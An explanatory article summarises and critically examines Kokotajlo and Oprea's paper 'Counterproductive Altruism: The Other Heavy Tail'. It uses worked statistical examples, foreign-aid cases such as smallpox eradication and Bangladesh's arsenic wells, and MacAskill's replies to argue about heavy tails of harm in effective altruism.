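# Kokotajlo and Oprea's "Counterproductive Altruism: The Other Heavy Tail"

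## The paper and the idea of a heavy-tailed distribution of impact

*Counterproductive Altruism: The Other Heavy Tail* (2020) is a philosophy paper by Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea about how much good and harm people can do when they try to help others. It focuses on effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. Effective altruists commonly believe that a few interventions (projects, programmes, grants or policies with a charitable aim) do vastly more good than the rest. Kokotajlo and Oprea discuss six reasons for believing this and argue that they are also reasons for believing that a few interventions do vastly more harm than the rest. A counterproductive intervention is a well-meant one that leaves the world worse than if nobody had tried it. If the worst of these are as extreme as the best successes, a donor who looks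 only for successes overlooks harms that are just as large.

The peer-reviewed journal *Philosophical Perspectives* published the paper in December 2020 (volume 34, issue 1, pages 134–163). Kokotajlo was then a graduate student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and Oprea, the corresponding author, was at the Australian National University.

### What the appeal of effective altruism rests on

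Côté and Steuwer (2022), who are broadly sympathetic to effective altruism, say in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that it requires donors to maximise the beneficial impact of their gifts to charity. To do this, a donor has to compare charities she would never otherwise have looked at, and she may have to drop a cause she cares about.

Whether looking for the best charity is worth the trouble depends on how much charities differ in impact. Kokotajlo and Oprea contrast the differences between charities with a swimsuit that is 3% faster. That can decide a race, but few people would reorganise their giving or their career over a 3% difference. A donor who picks an average charity on sentiment forgoes about 3% of the good she could have done if the best charity is 3% better than the average, and 99% if it is a hundred times better.

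The appeal of EA therefore depends heavily on an empirical premise, which Kokotajlo and Oprea call the Heavy Tail Hypothesis (HTH). Roughly stated, it says that the top opportunities for doing good, whether causes, interventions or charities, achieve "orders of magnitude greater good" than average ones, and that they make up "a substantial portion of the total amount of good caused by altruistic interventions". (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.) The HTH requires top opportunities to be both far better than average and common enough to contribute a substantial share of the total. The first condition can hold without the second. If one charity in a billion did a thousand times the average amount of good, it would contribute only a millionth of the total.

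Someone could think that we ought to do the most good we can even if charities hardly differed in impact, but the principle would then make little practical difference. In this first form, the HTH covers only the right tail, the extremely beneficial interventions. Kokotajlo and Oprea then revise it by adding a heavy left tail of extremely harmful ones.

### What makes a tail heavy

A probability distribution gives the chance that a quantity will fall in any given range, and its tails are the ends, where the extreme values lie. QuantEcon's *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, a lecture for economics students, gives the normal distribution, or bell curve, as the classic example of a light-tailed distribution. Adult height is roughly normally distributed. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, and the tallest person in a city adds nothing noticeable to the total height of its inhabitants.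 Money is distributed differently, and according to the lecture, many and perhaps most of the important distributions in economics are heavy-tailed.

The dividing line is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding *x* falls by the same factor with each equal step outward. A tail is heavy if that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a machine-learning paper that uses the concept, sets up the definition through the tail function, which is the probability that a draw *X* exceeds *x*. The condition is that, for every positive number *s*, however small,

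$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty.$$

The term $e^{sx}$ grows exponentially. If the tail shrank exponentially too, the product of the two would go to zero for any small enough positive *s*. With a heavy tail, the product grows without bound for every positive *s*.

Two heavy-tailed distributions come up constantly in discussions of charity. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Adding up many independent factors tends to produce a normal distribution, whereas multiplying them tends to produce a log-normal one, the origin that *Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021) gives for it. The spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. A power law, or Pareto distribution, has the tail

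$$\Pr(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } x \ge x_{\min},$$

and a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. Every tenfold increase in *x* divides the chance by the same number, $10^{\alpha}$, no matter how far out one already is. In a log-normal distribution each further tenfold increase divides the chance by more than the one before, so the tail eventually thins out faster than any power law.

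As an illustration, take a power law with α = 1.16 and a minimum value of 1, and read each draw as the good that one intervention does per dollar. The median draw is about 1.8 and the mean is 7.25. The top fifth of draws holds about 80% of the total. About 1 draw in 210 exceeds 100, and those rare draws account for roughly 48% of all the good. About 1 in 3,000 exceeds 1,000. An exponential distribution with the same mean would produce a value above 100 about once in a million draws, and a value above 1,000 about once in $10^{60}$. As for the normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in $10^{23}$ draws, which for practical purposes is never. (One cannot describe the extremes of this power law in the same way, because with α below 2 its standard deviation is infinite.)

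A heavy tail in the formal sense is still not enough for the HTH. The formal definition concerns what happens as *x* grows without bound, while the HTH is about how much of the total the best interventions contribute. One measure of this concentration is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal and close to 1 when a single value makes up nearly the whole total. The table shows the Gini coefficients of four distributions, using the formulas listed in *Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios*, along with calculated shares of the total for the top 20% and top 1%.

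| Distribution | Formally heavy-tailed? | Gini coefficient | Share of top 20% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | No | 0.50 | 52% | 6% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | Yes | 0.52 | 56% | 9% |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | Yes | 0.84 | 88% | 37% |
| Power law, α = 1.16 | Yes | 0.76 | 80% | 53% |

The log-normal with σ = 1 counts as heavy-tailed and the exponential doesn't, but the log-normal is barely more concentrated. US incomes in 2019 were about as concentrated as the exponential row. According to Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, the top 1% of earners received about 6% of income and the top 20% received roughly half. (Wealth is considerably more concentrated.) If charities varied only as much as American incomes do, it would be a stretch to say that the very best did a substantial portion of all the good. So the HTH requires a large spread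 as well as a heavy tail. Writers also define "heavy tail" in several ways that cover different distributions, as the notes in *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'* explain, and the log-normal qualifies under only some of these definitions.

It is hard to tell from the available estimates which shape fits real interventions. *Effectiveness*, a blog post, plots cost-effectiveness estimates for global health and nutrition from a large compilation by the Disease Control Priorities Project, and a log-normal curve fits them much better than a normal one. If the data follow a power law, plotting value against rank on logarithmic axes should give a straight line. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance* makes this plot for the best interventions in education, health and climate change and gets nearly straight lines, though its author grants that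 a log-normal could also have produced them. Even *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, which tests a later edition of the same health data, ends with a wish for more figures from the outer tail to tell the two apart. The distinction matters because the two shapes diverge most where the very best interventions would lie.

The answer also depends on what one measures. The researcher Eva Vivalt found that effect sizes from randomised trials in development follow a normal distribution. As *Effectiveness* explains, this is different from claiming that the HTH is false. An effect size is the change in one outcome (such as chest pain after a household gets a better stove), in units of that outcome's standard deviation. It leaves out what the stove cost and how much chest pain matters compared with malaria. Including those factors in the product can spread the values much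 further apart.

### Three practices that a heavy right tail supports

According to Kokotajlo and Oprea, a heavy right tail would mean that anyone considering a new or unassessed intervention should give a relatively high probability to its being extremely valuable. It would also mean that, among interventions whose effectiveness people already know fairly well, some are orders of magnitude more effective than others. Kokotajlo and Oprea think that this justifies three familiar habits of effective altruists.

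The shape of the distribution matters a great deal for whether EA organisations should put effort into effectiveness research and into cause prioritization, the comparison of whole problem areas to decide where money and work do most good. As a rough calculation, suppose a donor can spend half her budget on research that reliably identifies the best of a hundred interventions. If their values follow the power law with α = 1.16, the best is typically worth about ten times the average per dollar, so the remaining half of her budget does about five times as much good as she could expect from spending all of it on an intervention picked at random. If the values instead follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a fifth of its mean, the best is only about 1.5 times the average, and she does less good by paying for the research than by picking at random. Real research is less reliable,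 which reduces the gain in the power-law case, but much of that gain could be lost and the research would still be worth funding.

Another habit is hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a rare large success. Holden Karnofsky (2016) set out the approach in *Hits-based giving*, where he said that the funder Open Philanthropy was open even to work that was more than 90% likely to fail. The model is venture capital, where a few enormous winners bring in most of the return. Open Philanthropy saw this as what philanthropists do best relative to other institutions. Now called Coefficient Giving, it still argues in much the same terms that governments have to justify their spending to voters and companies have to satisfy shareholders, while a philanthropist can back an unproven idea for decades. This approach guides a good deal of giving. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s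 CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that the organisation has given away $7 billion and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

The case for hits-based funding rests on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A grant that has a one-in-ten chance of producing 100 units of good, and otherwise produces nothing, has an expected value of 10, twice that of a safe grant that always produces 5. Yet a funder who makes ten such risky grants, with independent outcomes, has about a 35% chance of seeing all ten fail. Hits-based funders therefore need some tolerance for a poor record, and they have to judge a grant by its expected value when they made it rather than by its outcome.

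The third habit is scepticism about historical averages. A critic may point out that most past aid projects achieved little and infer that the next one will too. One can reconstruct the reply from a property of power laws that the newsletter Doodling Data describes. Samples from the same distribution can have very different averages, because only some include an extremely large value. In the power law with α = 1.16, a record of 50 past projects has a 79% chance of containing none that exceeds 100. Such a record will average around 3.8, although the true mean is 7.25. So the historical average will usually understate the value of trying again, even though it looks like solid evidence. Also, a donor who can tell good projects from bad ones is not choosing at random and has no reason to expect the average. The philosopher William MacAskill goes further and approximates the value of a whole class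 of interventions by that of its best member.

This reply gives a reason to distrust a disappointing average, but no positive reason to think that the unsampled part of the distribution contains a large success. That would require independent grounds for the HTH.

### The assumption of a floor at zero

A power law with a minimum of 1 and a log-normal distribution both take only positive values. Anyone who models the effectiveness of charities with one of these distributions alone therefore assumes, before looking at any evidence, that no charity makes things worse.

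The same assumption underlies one of the movement's favourite images. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in a talk that presents heavy tails as a key concept for effective altruists, compares doing good to mining for gold. A prospector who digs in the wrong place loses only his time and expenses. A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post that applies venture-capital ideas to giving, objects that nobody can find a negative amount of gold, whereas a well-meant project can do serious damage. The commenter adds that the analogy with venture capital has the same gap. A company with limited liability is generally never worth less than nothing to its shareholders, even if it does a great deal of harm to other people, whom an altruist is supposed to care about.

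Kokotajlo and Oprea question two versions of this assumption. The strict version is that an altruistic intervention is worth zero at worst. The weaker version is that some projects do harm, but the probability of harm falls so rapidly as the harm gets larger that one can safely ignore the catastrophic cases. Both versions are false if the left tail is heavy. Of the funder's ten risky grants, on average one succeeds and produces 100 units of good, and nine fail. The ten together are worth 100 if every failure is worth zero, but nothing if just one failure does as much harm as the success does good.

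## The arguments for a heavy tail of harm

Kokotajlo and Oprea discuss six arguments for heavy tails. Effective altruists had already sketched three of them (from extreme examples, from systematic data and from inefficient markets), but only to support a heavy right tail. The other three, from crowding out, from the way impact arises and from the burden of proof, are new.

### Extreme cases

Some attempts to help have done enormous good, and the eradication of smallpox is the usual example. If the right tail were as thin as an exponential distribution's, a success like this would be close to impossible, so a single case is enough to discredit that shape. By the same reasoning, one well-meant disaster on a comparable scale would discredit a thin left tail.

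Kokotajlo and Oprea hold that even whole classes of charity, such as food aid or billionaire philanthropy, can do net harm. Some individual projects in history may also have done so. China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign begun in 1958 to modernise farming and industry rapidly, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people by most estimates. From the 1970s, UNICEF and other agencies helped install wells across Bangladesh so that people could stop drinking surface water contaminated with germs. Much of the groundwater contained arsenic, which nobody had tested for, and tens of millions of people were exposed to it.

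Both cases are open to dispute. The wells also protected people from diarrhoea, so they belong in the left tail only if the poisoning outweighed that benefit. One could deny that the Great Leap Forward, as a dictatorship's economic policy, was altruism at all. But governments and an intergovernmental agency ran the smallpox campaign, so it would be inconsistent to count that success and exclude the famine merely because a state caused it. Excluding the famine because the state used force is easier to defend.

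I think a more serious problem is that the examples come without a denominator.

People remember extreme events, but a list of them doesn't show how often they happen. A sceptic can accept both disasters and still believe that nearly all failed projects do nothing, while a few successes change the world.

### Cost-effectiveness data

Systematic data could supply the denominator. The dataset best known to effective altruists is the second edition of the Disease Control Priorities Project's compilation, which combines trial results, disease models and prices to estimate what it costs to save a year of healthy life. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2013) compared its 108 interventions. They ranged from 0.02 to 300 healthy years per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best was 60 times as cost-effective as the median and 15,000 times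 as cost-effective as the worst.

Errors in these estimates widen their spread. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* tests this by simulation. It draws 10,000 "true" values from a power law, multiplies each by a random error of typically about 50%, and fits a new power law to the results. The fitted exponent is too low, which makes the tail look heavier than it is.

Choosing the top of a ranking makes matters worse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* explains that the option with the highest estimate will tend to be overestimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose a hundred programmes each do 10 units of good per dollar, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4. The top programme will then appear to do about 20 and the bottom one about zero, so error can also make good programmes look useless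 or harmful.

Real corrections can be large. In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell found spreadsheet errors in the compilation's figure for deworming. Correcting them raised the estimated cost of a healthy year from about $3 to over $300. GiveWell reports in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it mostly deals with the optimizer's curse by adjusting key inputs sceptically, but admits that it has not always done so. Benjamin Todd (2023), who reviewed several datasets for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guessed that using data to find the best interventions in a field multiplies a donor's impact by perhaps 3 to 10 compared with choosing at random. That gain is still large, but far smaller than a donor would expect from the raw figures.

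None of the 108 values is negative, but this is weak evidence about how often charity does harm. Researchers compile such lists to help health ministries choose among plausible treatments, so they have no reason to include one they expect to kill patients. *Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* points out that people search for effective interventions and slowly abandon those that fail, so the observed right tail can be fat even if the underlying one isn't. The same process removes harmful projects from the record. And if one intervention in a thousand were catastrophic, even a fair sample of 108 would have a 90% chance of containing none.

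Evaluations that allow for negative results do find some. Scared Straight took teenagers at risk of crime into prisons to frighten them out of it, and randomised trials found that it made them more likely to offend. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy, which puts a dollar value on the effects of social programmes, estimated in 2004 that the programme cost about $50 per participant and did about $11,000 of damage, or roughly $200 for every dollar spent. This is good evidence that a cheap, well-meant programme can do harm far out of proportion to its budget, but a single example can't establish that the distribution of harm has a heavy tail.

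### Weak feedback from the people affected

The argument from inefficient markets, on one reconstruction, is that charity lacks much of the discipline that markets impose on companies. If an ordinary company sells a bad product, its customers stop buying, and if it finds an unusually profitable line of business, competitors copy it until the extra profit is gone. In charity, the donor pays and somebody else receives, so a donor may never learn whether a project worked, and a charity can raise more money with a moving story than with good results. Excellent opportunities can therefore stay unfunded for years. The argument extends straightforwardly to harm, because donors who overlook a project that does great good may also overlook one that does great damage.

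Large funders do try to close the gaps. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy aims to equalise marginal returns by moving money between causes until the last dollar does about as much good in each. To the extent that this works, it uses up the opportunities in the right tail. Someone may already have done many of the most valuable things, such as telling people to boil dirty water.

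In a financial market, a trader who thinks a company is overvalued can bet against it and profit if she is right. A funder who believes a charity's project does harm can decline to support it but can't bet against it, and the project carries on if other donors like it. On this reasoning, a more efficient market for funding could thin out the right tail and leave the left tail as it was.

Feedback on obvious harm may, however, be stronger than feedback on obvious good, because victims of a visible disaster complain, journalists investigate and governments intervene, whereas nobody protests about a missed opportunity. Feedback on harm is weakest where the harm is slow, diffuse or hard to trace, as with the arsenic.

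In either case, poor feedback explains how extreme projects could survive, but it gives no reason to think anyone starts them.

### Crowding out

Suppose someone pursues a goal so valuable that success would put her far out in the right tail. Kokotajlo and Oprea point out that her effort may also prevent the goal from being reached, because someone more competent might have noticed the need and taken up the project if she had stayed away. In that case, her effort is "a failure of the same magnitude" as her success would have been.

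As an illustration, let the goal be worth 1,000. She has a 5% chance of making the decisive difference and a 2% chance of displacing a team that would have succeeded. The expected value of her effort is

$$0.05 \times 1{,}000 - 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 50 - 20 = 30.$$

If she ignores displacement, she overestimates the value of her project by two-thirds. If the chance of displacement rises above 5%, she does better not to pursue the project.

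This argument links the two tails more tightly than the earlier ones do. Let *V* be the value of the goals that people pursue, *p* the chance of a decisive success and *q* the chance of a displacement. If neither chance depends on the size of the goal, then for any positive *x*

$$\Pr(\text{impact} > x) = p \Pr(V > x), \qquad \Pr(\text{impact} < -x) = q \Pr(V > x).$$

With the numbers above, a loss of any given size is 40% as likely as a gain of that size, so the left tail has the same shape as the right.

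When an altruist's project crowds out a better one, however, the harm is a lost benefit. If her project displaces a team that would have cured a disease, the patients stay ill, but nobody is worse off than before. The project still counts as counterproductive because it is compared with what would have happened without it. Crowding out alone can never leave the world worse than if there had been no altruism at all. A donor who mainly fears poisoning a water supply may reasonably put this kind of failure in a different category.

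The loss may also be smaller than 1,000, because the displaced team will probably do something else. If its next project is worth 300, the loss is 700 and the expected value rises from 30 to 36. A newcomer can also attract people to a neglected problem and make others more likely to succeed. The 2% is an invented figure, and the true chance is very hard to estimate because teams that never form leave no record.

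### Multiplying the factors behind an impact

The effectiveness of a bed-net programme depends on how many nets a dollar buys, what share of families use them, how much malaria they prevent and how bad malaria is. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the effectiveness of interventions should be "at least log-normal" because it is typically the product of many independent variables like these.

Whether that is enough for the HTH depends on how much the factors vary. If σ is the standard deviation of a quantity's logarithm, the σ of a product of independent factors is the square root of the sum of their squared σs. Six factors that each typically vary by a multiple of 1.5 give a σ of about 1, which is too small for the HTH. If the multiple is 2.3, σ is about 2, which is large enough. Correlations between factors can also change the spread, which narrows if the cheapest programmes tend to have the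 weakest effects.

The left tail poses a more basic difficulty. A product of positive numbers is always positive, so multiplying factors can produce a left tail of harm only if at least one of them can be negative.

For example, suppose a programme trains teachers in a new method, and its impact is the product of the number of schools that adopt the method, the years they keep it and the size of the effect on each pupil. Each factor is equally likely to be 1 or 10. In one version the method always helps, and in the other it has a 20% chance of making pupils learn less.

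| Impact | Method always helps | 20% chance that it harms |
|---|---|---|
| +1,000 | 12.5% | 10% |
| +100 | 37.5% | 30% |
| +10 | 37.5% | 30% |
| +1 | 12.5% | 10% |
| −1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| −10 | 0 | 7.5% |
| −100 | 0 | 7.5% |
| −1,000 | 0 | 2.5% |
| **Expected value** | **166** | **100** |

Wide adoption and long use multiply whatever the method does, good or bad. One of the factors being multiplied can also realistically be negative. *Effectiveness* treats normally distributed effect sizes as compatible with log-normal cost-effectiveness, but this is true only if all the factors are positive. A normal distribution extends below zero. For example, an effect size with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is negative about 16% of the time. Multiplying those negative values by large positive factors produces a left tail.

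The table's assumption most open to challenge is that the sign is independent of the scale. Suppose schools notice when pupils learn less and drop the method after a year. The harmful outcomes then shrink by a factor of up to 10, the worst possible result becomes −100, and the expected value rises to 127. Early detection can thin the left tail even when one project in five does harm. It offers no protection where nobody measures the effect or the damage appears only after decades.

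Growth can work similarly to multiplication. Daniel's (2019) *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'* lists several mechanisms that generate power laws, including preferential attachment, in which whatever is already large attracts further growth. If being well known attracts donations, a popular but harmful charity would grow as readily as a good one.

### Beliefs before any research

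The last argument is about what people should believe before they have evidence. Kokotajlo and Oprea claim that, without specific research, a person's uncertainty about an intervention's effectiveness will span many orders of magnitude, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks interventions are all about equally effective. Applied to the left tail, the argument is that someone who knows almost nothing about a project cannot rule out great harm either. This requires uncertainty about whether the effect is positive or negative, as well as about its size, since a range of 1 to 1,000 is wide but contains no negative values.

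Wide uncertainty about each intervention doesn't show that interventions differ in value. Suppose a donor thinks each of a hundred charities is equally likely to do 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 units of good per dollar. Each has an expected value of about 278 units per dollar, so she has no reason to prefer any. If her uncertainties are independent, she should expect about 25 charities at each level, and she could find one of the best through research. But her uncertainties may all depend on one unknown. If the hundred charities run the same programme for hens, and she is unsure only how much a hen's suffering matters, they are all equally good and she gains nothing by comparing them.

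The opposite error is also possible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact* warns that the actual impacts of interventions may differ by many orders of magnitude even though their expected values, given what we know, are much closer.

A donor may have only her beliefs to base a decision on, though. Suppose that she gives a project a 98% chance of doing 5 units of good, a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. Its expected value is 4.9. If she had assumed that the worst possible result was zero, she would have got 14.9, about three times as much. She can make this correction without knowing that such disasters happen, as long as she can't reasonably put their probability near zero.

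DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, challenges the step from ignorance to a definite expected value. He argues that we can't even conceive of many of the futures that matter, and that our intuitive comparisons don't account precisely enough for what we have missed. In the example, the 1% chance of disaster is a guess. If it were 0.5%, and the ordinary outcome correspondingly more likely, the project would be worth about 10; at 2%, it would be worth about −5. Someone who can't narrow the range further has no basis for calling the project good or bad. The objection applies equally to the right tail, so a donor can't use it to justify counting speculative benefits while ignoring speculative harms.

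### Occurrence, heaviness and symmetry

The weakest of three claims one might make about the left tail is that large harms occur, and the historical cases are enough to support it. The claim that the tail is heavy needs more support, because it concerns how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger. The multiplication argument supports it if some factor can change sign and people don't reliably stop harmful projects before they grow. Crowding out also supports it if lost benefits count as harm. The burden-of-proof argument supports it only as a description of what an uninformed person should believe. The existing datasets provide almost no evidence either way, and weak feedback only removes one reason to doubt the claim.

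The tail of harms can be heavy and still be much lighter than the tail of benefits. Suppose an intervention is equally likely to help or harm, and that benefits follow a power law with α = 1.16 and harms a power law with α = 2, both with a minimum of 1. Both tails are heavy, but harms above 1,000 are about 330 times rarer than benefits above 1,000. Only crowding out and the multiplication argument give any reason to expect tails of the same shape, and both rest on the assumption that the chance of backfiring stays the same as the stakes rise. Even under that assumption, harms may be less frequent than benefits at every size, as they are in both worked examples.

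Data are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Daniel cites work by Aaron Clauset and colleagues, who found that the figures for wars and terrorism, among much else, are compatible with both a power law and a log-normal distribution. People count those harms carefully, and no comparable record exists for charity. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the tail of harm is heavy, meaning that the worst interventions do orders of magnitude more harm than ineffective or moderately harmful ones. Their thesis doesn't require the tails of harm and benefit to match.

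## What two heavy tails change in choosing causes and interventions

### The smallpox defence of foreign aid

Effective altruists often answer critics of foreign aid by pointing to a single success. Ord (2013), in *Aid works (on average)*, argues that critics find aid ineffective only because they leave out its biggest achievements, which came in health rather than economic growth. In his view, smallpox eradication and a few other health programmes "more than justify all aid spending to date".

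Center for Global Development's *Is Aid a Waste of Money?* (2013) calculates that if aid had achieved nothing except the end of smallpox, it would have cost about $78,300 per death prevented. Rich countries gave about $4.7 trillion in aid from 1960 onwards, at 2013 prices, and the end of smallpox prevented at least 60 million deaths. The cost per death is less than half of the roughly $160,000 that Britain's health service regards as good value. The smallpox programme alone cost about $25 per death prevented. MacAskill made the same argument in *Doing Good Better* (2015) and, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Aid effectiveness*, arrived at $40,000 per life.

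These figures are less certain than they look. Smallpox killed 1.5 to 3 million people a year before its eradication, according to a passage by MacAskill quoted in *Eradicating Smallpox v. World Peace* (2015). At that rate it would have killed 60 to 120 million people over forty years, but the disease might have declined anyway. Aid also paid for only about a third of the campaign. If it gets credit for a third of the 60 million lives, the cost rises to $235,000 per life, which is above the British threshold. The Center for Global Development gives aid full credit on the grounds that the campaign succeeded because of foreign money, though it admits that nobody can be certain of this.

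Kokotajlo and Oprea's argument raises a different problem. People who use the smallpox defence suppose that all other aid achieved nothing, and they present this as a large concession to the critics, but it is one only if the other aid did no net harm. At $160,000 per death, $4.7 trillion has to prevent about 29 million deaths to be good value. Harm from other aid equivalent to 31 million deaths would therefore push the whole budget below that threshold, and harm equivalent to 60 million would cancel the benefit. The famine of the Great Leap Forward was roughly this large, although foreign aid didn't cause it.

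Nobody has shown that aid did harm on that scale. Such harm would also have to outweigh aid's other successes, including its contribution to reductions in malaria, diarrhoea and other diseases that together prevent about 10 million deaths a year. Aid may well have done far more good than harm, but the smallpox example alone isn't enough to show it.

### Judging a class by its best member

Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that anyone who estimates the value of a class of interventions has to consider its worst members as well as its best. A class can do net harm even if it includes famous successes, and even if nearly all its members do good. They point out that this contradicts MacAskill's claim that the value of the best member approximates the value of the class.

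MacAskill defends a narrower position in *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* (2019), a reply to the philosopher Larry Temkin. He argues that a donor should care about the best aid programmes she can identify, and that the quality of average programmes is irrelevant. If someone recommends turmeric for depression and cites trials of turmeric, we would learn little by asking how often herbal remedies work in general.

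That is good advice for a donor who is choosing one charity. A government that is deciding whether to double its aid budget is in another position, because the new money will probably go to many programmes of mixed quality. So is a movement that urges thousands of people to found charities. Both need something close to the average of the class, and the best member can be a very poor guide to it. Take an invented class of 1,000 programmes of equal cost:

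| Number of programmes | Units of good each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 1 | 990 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 |
| 1 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| **1,000** | **−3.11 on average** | **−3,110** |

The world would be better off without this class of programmes, even though 99.9% of them are beneficial and the best do 100 units of good.

An evaluator who studies 50 of the programmes at random has a 95% chance of missing the harmful one, in which case her sample will average about +1.9. If she includes it, her sample will average about −98. Neither average is close to the true figure of −3.11. She would have to study 950 programmes to have a 95% chance of including the harmful one. A reassuring average from a short record therefore deserves as much distrust as a disappointing one.

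The left tail also matters to the donor who picks a single charity, because she has to recognise a good one. In a passage of *Doing Good Better* that *William MacAskill misrepresents the evidence underlying his key arguments* quotes and attacks, MacAskill compares health programmes, the best of which appears 500 times as effective as the worst. He argues that even if the highest estimates were fifty times too optimistic, it would still be vital to focus on the best programmes. On his numbers, the best would still be ten times as good as the worst. Dividing an estimate by fifty can never make it negative, so this way of allowing for error assumes that the programme helps. An estimate of the diarrhoea prevented by the Bangladeshi wells would still have looked excellent after any reasonable discount.

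### When the expected value turns negative

A heavy left tail doesn't by itself make a class of interventions a bad bet. Let *q* be the share of projects that do harm, *b* the average benefit of the helpful ones and *h* the average damage of the harmful ones. The expected value of a project drawn at random is

$$(1-q)\,b - q\,h.$$

If harms and benefits have the same distribution of sizes, then *h* equals *b* and the expression becomes $(1-2q)\,b$. With 10% of projects harmful, the expected value is 0.8*b*, a fifth less than if every project helped. For the power law with α = 1.16, the expected value falls from 7.25 to 5.8. The projects are still well worth funding, even though the tail of harm is as heavy as the tail of benefit.

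The expected value is negative only if *h* is more than $(1-q)/q$ times *b*. When one project in ten backfires, the average harm has to be more than nine times the average benefit. Only one of the 1,000 programmes in the class backfires, so the harm has to be more than 999 times the average benefit, and it is about 2,640 times.

How heavy each tail is therefore matters a great deal, and small differences can decide the result. Suppose 10% of projects are harmful and benefits follow a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, which gives them a mean of 3. If harms follow a power law with α = 1.1, their mean is 11 and the expected value of a project is +1.6. If the exponent for harms is 1.03, their mean is about 34 and the expected value is −0.7. It would take an enormous record of failed projects to tell 1.1 from 1.03, and no such record exists. (With exponents of 1 or less in both tails,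 both means are infinite and the expected value is undefined. Real harms and benefits presumably have some upper limit, but the calculation then depends heavily on where one puts it.)

In cause prioritization, the size of the loss from projects that backfire often matters less than how it varies between causes. If 10% of projects backfire in every cause, and harms match benefits in size, every cause loses a fifth of its value and the ranking stays the same. But suppose successful projects do 10 units of good on average in cause A and 8 in cause B, while 20% of A's projects and 5% of B's backfire, doing as much harm on average as their cause's successes do good. The average project is then worth 6 units in A and 7.2 in B, but a donor who counted only successes would pick A. Hits-based funders are especially prone to this mistake because the chance that an untried project with a large possible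 benefit will backfire is often unknown.

Temkin worried that aid might do harm, for example by drawing skilled people out of local jobs or by undermining local governments, though he acknowledged that he offered no empirical evidence for this. MacAskill replies that almost any action might harm someone, and that buying goods that international companies make in poor countries would raise nearly all the same worries. He argues that what matters is the size and probability of the possible benefits and harms.

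This is correct, and Kokotajlo and Oprea can agree with it, because their thesis is about the sizes and probabilities of harms. Listing things that could go wrong is not enough to condemn a charity, though its defenders shouldn't treat unmeasured harms as zero either. MacAskill's evidence on the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, is strongest on observable failures. Critics had claimed that people use the nets for fishing and so deplete fish stocks. He answers that surveys find over 80% of the nets hanging six months after distribution, and that the fishing story rests on one study around Lake Tanganyika, which shows no link to depleted stocks. John Q (2024), in *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people*, considers the fishing trivial compared with the lives that anti-malaria programmes save.

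Surveys of this kind reveal much less about harms that are rare or take decades to appear. MacAskill accepts that the nets probably contribute to insecticide resistance. He also discusses a model in which the benefits of donations add up while the harms multiply, so that each donation does good but a million together do harm. He sees no reason to believe this model, but resistance might be a harm of this kind, since it depends on how widely people use the insecticide. Malaria specialists still recommend the nets, however, and a donor who has read this evidence has much better grounds for giving than one who knows only that bednets are a form of foreign aid.

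### Whether the tails cancel

If the most promising interventions also carry the worst risks, the two tails might partly cancel. The expected values of interventions would then be closer together, and it would matter less which one a donor chose. For example, a safe project might be worth 5 units of good, while an ambitious one has a 1% chance of doing 100,000 units of good. Counting only the possible good, the ambitious project is worth 1,000 units, or 200 times as much as the safe one. If it also has a 0.9% chance of doing 100,000 units of harm, it is worth only 100 units, or 20 times as much.

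But the shrinkage is sensitive to small changes in the chance of disaster. If that chance is 0.8%, the ambitious project is worth 200, and if it is 1.1%, the project is worth −100. A donor therefore has more reason to investigate, because the project's value depends on a small difference between two small probabilities. If she can't estimate that difference at all, she may have to treat the two projects as incomparable rather than as about equally good.

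Cancellation also does not narrow the differences between the actual results of interventions. In the class of 1,000 programmes, adding the harmful one lowers the bottom of the range from 1 to −5,000, while the top stays at 100. Cancellation narrows the differences in expected value only if the harms follow a rather particular pattern. Ord told a UK parliamentary committee that, of two interventions picked at random from the health compilation he analysed, the better is on average 100 times as cost-effective as the worse. If side effects destroy half the value of each, the ratio remains 100. To bring two such interventions level, side effects would have to destroy 99% of the better one's value and almost none of the other's. That could happen if, say, the better intervention works by changing a whole country's policy and the other treats patients one at a time, but there is no reason to expect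 it in general.

### Research into possible disasters

Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that preventing somebody from doing enormous harm they were about to do does enormous good, so an intervention that stops a project in the left tail is itself in the right tail. They infer that a heavy left tail gives effective altruists even more reason to do prioritization research, and that some of that research should look for downside risks.

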